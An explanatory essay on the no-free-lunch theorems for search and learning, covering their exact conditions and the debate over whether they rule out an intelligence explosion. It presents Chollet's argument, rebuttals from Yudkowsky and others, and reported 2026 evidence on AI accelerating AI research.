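# The no-free-lunch objection to superintelligence and its rebuttals

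## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems prove that all methods of search, or of learning, perform equally well when averaged over a suitably symmetric set of problems. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used them to argue that there can be no intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. Many writers on AI risk think such an explosion could produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at practically all intellectual tasks. They answer that the theorems average over problems quite unlike those in the real world.

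### The search theorem

The best-known theorem concerns black-box search, the search for a good input to a function when the only way to learn about the function is to evaluate it at chosen points. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give drug design as an example. The inputs are mixtures of chemicals, and a mixture's value is the patients' chance of recovery. Trials are expensive, so the searcher wants to find the best mixture in as few trials as possible.

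Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for a rather narrow set-up. The sets of possible inputs and possible values are both finite, which is a minor restriction on a digital computer because every number there has a fixed length in bits. A problem is any function from inputs to values. With N inputs and V values there are V^N such functions, and the theorem gives them all equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each is equally likely (a uniform prior). A search algorithm is a rule that uses the points tried so far and the values found there to pick a point not yet tried. After m evaluations it has produced a sequence of m values, and its performance score may depend only on that sequence. For example, the score could be the highest value found so far or the number of evaluations before the first acceptable value.

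Now take any two algorithms A and B, any number of evaluations m, any scoring rule s and any score k. Write Y(f, m, A) for the sequence of values that A obtains from m evaluations of the function f. The theorem is then an equality between two counts:

number of functions f with s(Y(f, m, A)) = k  =  number of functions f with s(Y(f, m, B)) = k

The theorems prove that any two algorithms have the same distribution of scores across all possible functions, not just the same average. If algorithm A scores 90 on exactly a thousand functions, algorithm B also scores 90 on exactly a thousand, though usually on different ones. The result extends to algorithms that make random choices, including random search, so an algorithm that beats random search on some class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

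### Three inputs, eight functions

For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, a, b and c, and the goal is to find an input with the value 1. There are eight such functions. Each can be named by its three values in order, so 011 is the function with 0 at a, 1 at b and 1 at c.

One searcher always evaluates a, then b, then c. A second searcher starts at b and adapts to what it finds. If it finds a 0, it evaluates c and then a, and if it finds a 1, it evaluates a and then c.

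| Function | Values found, fixed order | Evaluations to first 1 | Values found, adaptive rule | Evaluations to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | none | 000 | none |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Both columns of values contain the same eight sequences, once each, in a different row order, so any score that depends only on the sequence has the same total for both searchers. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, each searcher needs 11 evaluations in total to find a 1, an average of 11/7.

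The reason is that earlier results don't help the searcher choose its next point. Suppose the adaptive searcher has just found a 0 at b. Four functions fit that record: 000, 001, 100 and 101. Two of them have a 1 at a, and two have a 1 at c, so it makes no difference where the searcher looks next. The same holds after every possible record, and Wolpert and Macready use this fact to prove the theorem by induction. Whichever points an algorithm picks, V^(N−1) functions match the first value it finds, and each further evaluation divides the number of matching functions by V. Every algorithm therefore produces any given sequence of m values on V^(N−m) functions. In the example, each two-digit sequence comes from two functions and each three-digit sequence from one.

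For the same reason, hill-climbing and hill-descending perform equally well on average, even when the goal is to find a maximum. A hill-climber looks at the neighbours of its current point and moves to the highest, while a hill-descender moves to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready remark that one might expect the climber to win. Suppose, though, that the inputs lie in a row, with heights from 1 to 10, and a searcher has found a 4 with a 7 right beside it. The climber tries the next point beyond the 7, and the descender tries the next point beyond the 4. Of all the functions that contain those two readings, exactly one in ten has a 10 at the climber's new point, and the same fraction has a 10 at the descender's. The climber gains no advantage because the average includes functions on which the slope collapses as well as those on which it continues upward.

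Two methods with equal totals can still differ. In the table, the adaptive rule is faster than the fixed order on three functions and slower on only two. The totals balance because the adaptive rule is slower by two evaluations on the function 100 and never faster by more than one. Someone who wanted to limit how far their method could fall behind the other would therefore have a reason to prefer the fixed order. Wolpert and Macready call such asymmetries "head-to-head" minimax distinctions, and they admitted they knew very little about how common or how large they are.

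### The learning version

A learning algorithm receives a training set, which is a list of inputs with their correct labels, and must predict the labels of other inputs. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, so remembering the training labels does not improve a learner's score. Every learner has the same expected error on those inputs when averaged over all possible labelings with equal weight on each.

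Suppose a training set drawn from the same three inputs gives both a and b the label 0. Two labelings fit this data, 000 and 001. A learner that predicts 0 for c is right under the first, and a learner that predicts 1 is right under the second, so both have an average error of one half. More training data would not help, because after any run of zeros, as many labelings have a 0 next as have a 1.

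Wolpert illustrates the result with cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms that trains each candidate on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most. On the uniform average, the two methods do equally well. Wolpert also drew a consequence for learning theory. Even if a learner draws on only a limited stock of simple rules and fits a large training set almost perfectly, we can't conclude that its error on unseen cases is probably small without some assumption about the labeling.

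The learning result holds when the score counts mistakes, a restriction that popular accounts often omit. Wolpert found that under quadratic loss, where the penalty is the square of the distance between the prediction and the truth, some learners do better than others even with no assumption about the target. In the example, a learner that predicts ½ for c has a loss of ¼ whatever the truth is, while a learner that predicts 0 or 1 has an average loss of ½. The gain comes from hedging and does not depend on the training data. Wolpert also showed that, even under such scores, any algorithm is equivalent on average to a randomised version of itself.

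In the university lecture *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) derives the search and learning results from one assumption, that the value at one input carries no information about the value at any other. Under this assumption, past evaluations cannot guide the next choice, and training data cannot improve a prediction. Toussaint calls the theorem "almost trivial" and says the non-trivial part is what to make of it. That seems right about the mathematics, since the assumption removes all the information a searcher or learner could use.

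### Exactly when equality holds

The 1997 theorem averages over every possible function. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley established how much smaller the set of functions can be before some algorithm outperforms the others on average. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, restates and extends their result.

Under the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, when every function in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which input receives which value always produces another function in the set. For example, {001, 010, 100} is closed because moving the single 1 always produces another member.

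On {001, 010, 100}, any search order finds the 1 after one evaluation for one of the functions, two for another and three for the third, so the average is 2. Igel and Toussaint show that if n of the N inputs are good, the expected number of evaluations until the first good one is (N+1)/(n+1), which here is 4/2 = 2. The formula also gives the 11/7 above. The three functions with a single 1 need 2 evaluations each on average, the three with two 1s need 4/3 each, and 111 needs one, for a total of 11 evaluations over seven functions.

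This closed set also shows that Toussaint's assumption is stronger than the search theorem needs. In {001, 010, 100} the values carry information about each other, since a 1 at a means 0s at b and c. A learner could use that to predict the two zeros, but it doesn't help a searcher choose the next point, because the record implies the same thing about every untried point. Search algorithms tie whenever this is true, even if the searcher knows a good deal about the untried points collectively.

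Three functions contain a 1 and never fall in value from a to b to c: 001, 011 and 111. This set is not closed, because shuffling 001 gives 010, which is missing. A searcher who starts at c always finds a 1 on the first evaluation. A searcher who checks a, then b, then c needs three, two and one evaluations respectively, an average of 2. Neither searcher is cleverer in general. The first does better because every function in this set has a 1 at c, and on the mirror-image set, 100, 110 and 111, their results would swap. Most sets are not closed. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint derive a formula for the number of closed sets, which gives 15 of the 255 non-empty sets in the three-input case.

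The theorem also doesn't require all functions to be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint extended it to unequal probabilities, proving that all algorithms tie on every measure if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. Suppose each of three inputs independently has a one in ten chance of having the value 1. Then 000 has probability 0.729 and 111 has probability 0.001, so the distribution is far from uniform. But 001, 010 and 100 each have probability 0.081, and the three functions with two 1s are also equally likely, so all algorithms still tie. A searcher who knows that 1s are rare can expect a long search for one, but has no reason to start with any particular input.

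To show that the condition is necessary, Igel and Toussaint take a case that violates it and construct two searchers whose average scores differ. Suppose 001 is more likely than 100. A searcher that checks a, b, c in that order obtains the sequence 0, 0, 1 exactly when the function is 001, while one that checks c, b, a obtains it exactly when the function is 100. If that sequence scores 1 and any other scores 0, the first searcher has the better average.

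That score is artificial. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the "only if" half guarantees that algorithms differ on some performance measure when the set is not closed, but they may still tie on the measure one cares about. For example, if the score is the best value found after all three evaluations, every searcher also ties on 001, 011 and 111. The failure of the no-free-lunch condition therefore makes an advantage possible but does not determine its size.

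### What the theorems leave out

The theorems leave out several advantages that one algorithm can have over another. Wolpert and Macready say that their results do not cover measures such as clock time. An algorithm that computes for a year between evaluations therefore ties with one that computes for a microsecond, if both make the same number of evaluations. Wolpert and Macready also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates by examining partial solutions. Such a method is not searching a black box, because it uses more information than the values of finished candidates.

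The theorem also depends on the ban on repeated evaluations. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, show that it fails if an algorithm may revisit points and each visit counts. A searcher who evaluates a twice before moving on to b and c needs 14 evaluations in total to find a 1 in each of the seven functions that contain one, an average of 2 instead of the 11/7 needed without repeats. More generally, Marshall and Hinton prove that a randomly chosen complete enumeration of the inputs is expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits points needlessly. Enumeration also takes little computation, since its time per evaluation and total memory grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. This makes it hard to improve on when all non-repeating methods tie on evaluations.

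Infinite sets of inputs raise a technical difficulty, because researchers dispute whether a sensible probability distribution over functions on a continuous space can make every value independent of its neighbours. Toussaint thinks a looser version of the result still holds: if values at points that are not close together carry no information about each other, no algorithm that stays away from the points it has already tried can search intelligently.

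*Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, by Wolpert and Macready, describes an exception to the search theorem that the two proved in 1997. The paper studies self-play, in which strategies play training games against each other to produce a champion, which then meets an outside opponent. It scores a champion by its result against the most damaging reply that the opponent could make. That reply may never have occurred in training, so the score depends on parts of the payoff function that nobody has sampled, whereas the 1997 theorem covers scores that depend only on the values the search has found.

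Their smallest example has two strategies, two possible replies to each, and a payoff of ½ or 1 for every pairing, which makes 16 possible payoff functions. Each method gets two training games. The first method tests both replies to strategy 1, keeps strategy 1 if it scores 1 both times, and otherwise switches to strategy 2. The second tests one reply to each strategy and keeps the higher scorer, with ties going to strategy 1. In 7 of the 16 functions, at least one strategy scores 1 against both replies. The first method always finds such a strategy in these cases, because if strategy 1 fails, strategy 2 is the only candidate left. The second method misses one case, in which both strategies score 1 in their single test but only strategy 2 would score 1 against both replies. Averaged uniformly over all 16 functions, the worst-case payoff of the chosen strategy is 23/32 for the first method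 and 22/32 for the second.

The gap widens in larger games. With many strategies and finely graded payoffs, testing one strategy exhaustively gives an expected result about 37 percent better than choosing a champion with no training games, while spreading the tests thinly gives almost no improvement. The exhaustive method is better on average, but not for every payoff function. In simulations with up to 50 strategies, it did at least as well as thin testing on 62 to 74 percent of them. Wolpert and Macready add that the original theorem still generally applies to biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another and nobody selects a champion for a later contest.

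## How Chollet's argument runs from the theorem to the impossibility of an intelligence explosion

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made his case in the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a program slightly better than people at general problem-solving, which would start the explosion by designing a better AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

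Chollet did not argue that machines will never surpass people. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually, but he denied that such an AI could go on to build something greater than itself. The part of his case that starts from the no-free-lunch theorem runs as follows:

1. No problem-solving algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
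3. Intelligence therefore exists only relative to a specific problem, and there is no such thing as general intelligence.
4. Human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and it depends on a human body, a human upbringing and human culture.
5. Improving a brain alone therefore cannot raise its intelligence without limit.
6. An AI that redesigns its own software therefore cannot set off an intelligence explosion.

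The opening premise fairly summarizes the theorem if "across all possible problems" means on the uniform average. Whether real problems resemble that average is a separate dispute. The rest of the argument has difficulties even if one accepts both the premise and the definition of intelligence as a problem-solving algorithm.

### Why the theorem does not rule out general intelligence

The theorem rules out general intelligence only if "general" means better than chance on average over every possible problem. Predictions of superintelligence require only a machine that outperforms people on the problems people care about, such as proving theorems, designing drugs or writing software.

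Suppose there are a thousand possible problems and people care about ten of them. On each of those ten, a machine scores 90 and people score 40. The theorem requires equal averages over all thousand, so people must make up the difference on the other 990. They could do so by scoring 90 to the machine's 40 on just ten of them, which could all be problems that nobody will ever meet. Averaged over all possible problems, a human engineer also does no better than random search, so the theorem cannot set a ceiling at the human level.

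Chollet also denied general intelligence on empirical grounds. He wrote that every intelligent system we know, including Go programs, image classifiers and octopuses, is highly specialised, and that humans are specialised in being human. Yudkowsky replied that the "specific problem" a mind solves can be a very broad class of problems. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. Because specialisation comes in degrees, an argument against superintelligence would have to show that humans are already nearly as general as a mind can be.

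Chollet drew finer distinctions in a later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he ranked systems by how far they can go beyond the situations they have already met. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs has "local" generalisation. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have "broad" generalisation. He then thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had "extreme" generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He now called this ability "general intelligence", though he considered human intelligence general only in a limited sense. He also described "universality", a wider ability that would cover any task a system could practically tackle in our universe. He did not consider universality a reasonable goal for AI, and he noted that even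 it differs from the theorem's "any task at all".

That concession matters for the 2017 argument because, if there are several levels of generality between a single task and any task at all, a theorem about any task at all does not show which of those levels a machine can reach. More recently, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet has argued that simply scaling up models has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems on their own. This position is about how to build general AI and leaves open whether such an AI could rapidly improve itself.

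### The argument would also rule out humans

The reasoning would also rule out human intelligence, as *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on the website Arbital, argues. The human brain is a physical system that solves real-world problems, so no correct theorem can prevent a physical system from working at least that well.

This reply defends only the possibility of human-level machines. Yudkowsky extends it by asking why Chollet's argument doesn't also prevent humans from far outperforming chimpanzees. By Chollet's reasoning, a chimpanzee's intelligence is specialised in being a chimpanzee and depends on its body and upbringing, so a better brain should not have taken any primate far beyond that level. An observer might have added that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but humans build them and share about 95 percent of their genetic material with chimpanzees.

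Chollet's partial answer is that intelligence grows when a mind, its senses and limbs, and its environment evolve together, as happened with our ancestors. But this answer allows intelligence to rise far above the present human level, as long as bodies, tools and culture change too. The remaining disagreement is about how fast this can happen, and the no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on that.

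Chollet also appealed to differences among people. If brains were the deciding factor, he argued, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks people are too alike for this to be good evidence. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, and he could not have been born with complex mental machinery that other people lack. If an adaptation needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand (½ to the tenth power) inherits all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species, though it can differ between species. So the modest effects of high IQ are weak evidence about a mind with a different design.

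### How much experience a mind needs

To argue that intelligence is tied to a body, Chollet imagines a newborn human's brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would survive more than a few days. The brain is innately adapted to a body with grasping hands, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head. He also says that feral children, who grow up without human company, can no longer learn language when they return to it. He concludes that tuning the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

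Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience to turn general ability into a particular skill. He objects to the inference that it must need a lot of experience or take a long time to acquire it. If an AI could learn to control an octopus body in three days, the need for practice would hardly hold it back.

His answer on feral children is that human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. The fact that humans lack such a brain doesn't show that one is impossible. Animals never evolved wheels or steel bones either, but engineers build with wheels and steel.

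Yudkowsky's main example comes from Go. Human players learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger players. He doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent the game alone and then beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo started from a collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human. At least in Go, a machine could do without the culture that every human master depends on.

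The example shows that a machine can gather experience quickly, which is different from needing little of it. AlphaGo Zero was able to play millions of games in those three days because Go has exact rules and a computer can play out a game and determine the winner very fast. A drug trial, by contrast, doesn't finish sooner if the researcher thinks faster. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that Go differs sharply from the general problems humans solve, but he sees no reason to believe in such a divide and knows of no theorem that establishes one. His point about theorems is fair, but how much an AI could learn from simulations, existing data and a few well-chosen experiments probably varies a great deal from field to field.

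A rapid rise in intelligence could end at a limit far above the human level and still be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compares Chollet's inference to calling a supernova harmless because its heat is finite.

### Hoel's broader principle

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar case in July 2017, before Chollet's essay appeared. In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, now on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel does not rely directly on the theorem, because it covers every possible problem without weighting them by likelihood. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that in evolution, engineering and intelligence, a gain in one ability brings a loss in another.

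Hoel asks the reader to imagine a superorganism that is fitter than the best-adapted species in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that nobody could build such a creature, even though one can define it. He thinks the same of a single brain or neural network that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers and plans world domination. Even a competent generalist, he adds, would lose to specialists in each field. As evidence, he cites the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another, and research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

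Hoel gives up the theorem to avoid its unrealistic average, so he has to support his principle with evidence instead of a proof. Some of that evidence has weakened. In a later note, Hoel acknowledges that individual systems now do very well across multiple tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

The superorganism is also too demanding a comparison, because it has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, while a superintelligence only has to beat humans. As one reader commented under Hoel's essay, trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans could be far from that limit. Humans outdo lizards at a huge variety of problems. Another reply to Hoel, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human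 cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence.

### Chollet's arguments that do not need the theorem

Chollet is more persuasive on how progress happens. He argues that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and other shared tools. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. No individual can build an AI greater than a human mind, but civilisation may, because it has been improving its own tools for millennia. Chollet thinks this self-improvement produces roughly linear progress, because when one part of a system speeds up, other parts become bottlenecks, and as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. By his estimate, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expects better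 AI to contribute to this process without fundamentally changing it.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science looks linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a unified agent to have the same trouble. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around scarce inputs. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not run new physical experiments, he guesses that progress might speed up only fifty-fold, which would still be enormous. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence on history, but disagrees that scientific progress is linear. He argues that science has been accelerating because it produces tools for more science. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

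Both sides accept that there are feedback loops and bottlenecks, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of AI research but also makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. Improvements then arrive at a steady pace, much as Chollet expects. If each improvement makes the next only one and a half times as hard to find, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until something else runs short, such as computer chips. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

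The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a version of the bottleneck argument in 2026. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and humans remaining the bottleneck on essential work that is hard to formalise. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes, more moderately, that shortages of training data, one possible bottleneck, would slow an explosion without stopping it.

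Recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. The agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although AI was automating some components. But a month later, DeepMind's new head credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks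 studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck in the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A sustained doubling would count against Chollet's claim that progress is linear without amounting to an explosion. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

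## The reply that real-world problems are structured

The usual reply to Chollet is that the theorem averages over possible worlds, almost all of which are noise, whereas the real world has structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, regards the theorem as the trivial statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to establish the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

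The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a simple version of the argument in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. He compares the theorem's functions to secret rolls of a die, one for each input, and argues that inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like guessing those rolls.

### A ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky makes the argument more precise by ranking several ways of predicting coin flips from narrow to general. The narrowest always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, but it can't learn that a coin has a different bias.

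Laplace's rule of succession is more general. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M+1)/(M+N+2) on the next flip. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two in three. It can learn any bias but no other pattern. If the flips keep repeating HTT, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a human soon notices the repetition and predicts each flip with near certainty.

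Solomonoff induction, the most general method, considers every program that could generate the sequence of flips. It starts from the universal prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. As the flips come in, it discards the programs that got them wrong and predicts with the rest. It would eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate, but no real computer can run it in full.

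Yudkowsky argues that each of these methods does well in a wider range of patterned environments than the one before. Under a uniform prior the ranking disappears, because even after a thousand perfect alternations of heads and tails, the pattern is as likely to break as to continue.

### The price of generality over 100 flips

This loss can be measured in bits. A predictor that gave probability p to the outcome that occurred loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of ½, two for ¼ and none for certainty. A predictor that considers all sequences equally likely loses exactly 100 bits over 100 flips, whatever happens. Laplace's rule loses log₂(101 × N) bits in total, where N is the number of ways to arrange the observed heads among the 100 flips.

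| Heads in 100 flips | Uniform prior | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Correct bias known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 117.2 | 103.0 | 100 |
| 73 | 100 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| 7 | 100 | 178.9 | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 45.4 | 6.7 | 0 |

Over 100 flips, the total log loss of Laplace's rule is at most about 3 bits higher than that of the uniform prior, and it can be 93 bits lower. The possible excess grows very slowly, reaching about 10 bits over a million flips with equal numbers of heads and tails.

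A predictor can also learn further kinds of pattern with little added loss. On 100 flips of the HTT sequence, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 95.6 bits. Suppose a predictor splits its initial confidence equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that some block of three flips repeats forever, with all eight blocks equally likely. Its loss on the HTT sequence is only about 4 bits, one from the split and three from the block. On any other sequence, its loss is at most one bit more than that of Laplace's rule. Solomonoff induction spreads its initial confidence over all programs, and its total loss on a sequence is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

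All of this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Laplace's rule beats the uniform prior only if at least 61 of the 100 flips come out the same way, which is true of about 3.5 percent of all possible sequences. Averaged over every sequence, its loss is about 102.3 bits, compared with 100 for the uniform prior. Byrnes notes that Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever on some sequences. One such sequence always takes the outcome that the predictor considers less likely. The reply therefore depends on the world producing patterned sequences far more often than a fair coin would.

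### How special the theorem's conditions are

When all functions in a set are equally likely, search algorithms perform equally on every measure only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint calculate how rare such sets are. With eight inputs and two possible values, there are 256 functions and 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets of functions. Permuting a function's inputs never changes how many of them have the value 1, so a closed set must contain either all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them. There are nine possible numbers of 1s, from zero to eight, which gives 2^9 − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets, or about 4 × 10^−75 of the total.

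This fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because nature doesn't pick sets of problems at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the rare closed sets could be the important ones, but they offer a better reason to doubt it. In most real problems, some inputs are neighbours, and values differ by only a limited amount between neighbours. Suppose each function in a set gives the temperature at points along a road, where temperatures range from 0 to 30 degrees but never differ by more than 5 between adjacent points. Shuffling the temperatures can put 0 next to 30, which produces a function outside the set. Any limit on steepness that is smaller than the full range of values breaks closure in this way, as does any limit on the number of local minima that is below the largest number possible.

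Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, points out that the theorem also conflicts with ordinary assumptions about similarity. If it holds, two designs that share 98 percent of their features are no more likely to perform alike than two that share 2 percent.

Streeter's main argument is that the programs used to calculate a problem's values are far shorter than a table of those values. For a problem with 500-byte inputs and 4-byte values, the table would take up 2^4005 bits, while the program might take up tens of megabytes. Streeter proves that the functions computable by programs below a certain length do not form a closed set, because there are too few short programs to cover every shuffle. With 32-byte inputs and one-byte values, the permitted length would have to exceed about 9 × 10^77 bits before the theorem could apply. Streeter admits that this doesn't show any algorithm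 beats random search.

### Learning under a simplicity prior

Proving that a learner benefits from structure requires a definition of structure. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A short program can print a million 1s, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly need a program of about a million bits. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for large objects but can matter a lot for small ones.

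In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the uniform prior over labelings with the universal prior. They prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half, provided there are enough inputs and the training set includes all but a fixed number of them. They call this result "extremely weak".

Their second, stronger result concerns a learner that picks the simplest labeling consistent with its training data. If the true labeling has a complexity of K bits and the learner sees a small fraction θ of n labels, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/(nθ). For a labeling of 1,000 bits on a million inputs, with a tenth of the labels known, this bound is about 2 percent, ignoring some smaller terms.

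The learner also needs varied examples. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary strings, and each string's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and mislabel the other eight. Choosing the training examples at random makes this very unlikely. No computer can run the ideal learner exactly, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest that standard compression programs could approximate it.

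### Evidence from real data and neural networks

These proofs help only if real problems are simple and practical learners prefer simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested both conditions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), using models that are now several generations old.

They compressed the data with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, which reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. The probability that uniformly random data would compress this far is below 10^(−1,292,913,987) for the reviews and even smaller for the speech. After random shuffling, the same collections compressed only to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, which means much of the structure was in the order of the data.

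Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share the same kind of structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, to predict the labels. The networks predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. An upper limit on the networks' error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to the measured error. A preference for simple solutions could therefore explain most of the networks' success on data unlike photographs.

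Language models showed a similar bias towards simple sequences. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer arithmetic formulas, and the bias was stronger in its larger versions.

The evidence that this preference for simplicity exists before training is much weaker. Goldblum and colleagues generated binary sequences of length 100 and measured complexity by the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36. Sequences from an untrained GPT-2 averaged 98.00, while those from the trained versions averaged between 46 and 61. With 100,000 sequences per model, the difference between the random and untrained averages is statistically clear but tiny. In this test, nearly all the preference came from training.

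Goldblum and colleagues also questioned the common inference that each problem needs its own hand-picked learner. GoogLeNet, a small image network, scored 93.8 percent on the small dataset CIFAR-10, where the larger network ViT scored 72.0. On the much larger ImageNet, ViT scored 81.1 percent and GoogLeNet 69.8. A weighted combination that favoured GoogLeNet unless the data supported ViT matched the better network on both datasets, with 93.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 81.1 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 72.0 percent, three points below GoogLeNet alone.

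A system can choose among learners automatically with surprisingly little data. If it tries 100 million models on 20,000 test cases and keeps the best, there is a better than 99 percent chance that the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the test cases. This assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the test cases.

These experiments used datasets already collected for machine learning, so the data may be easier to learn than the average real problem. Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove their findings for all data. But the experiments rule out the uniform prior as a description of the data they tested, and show that one learner can use structure from very different fields.

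### Why search gains less than prediction

The universal prior helps much less in black-box search. Everitt and colleagues prove that a free lunch exists, meaning that some algorithms find the maximum sooner on average than others once there are enough inputs. But for every algorithm, the expected number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

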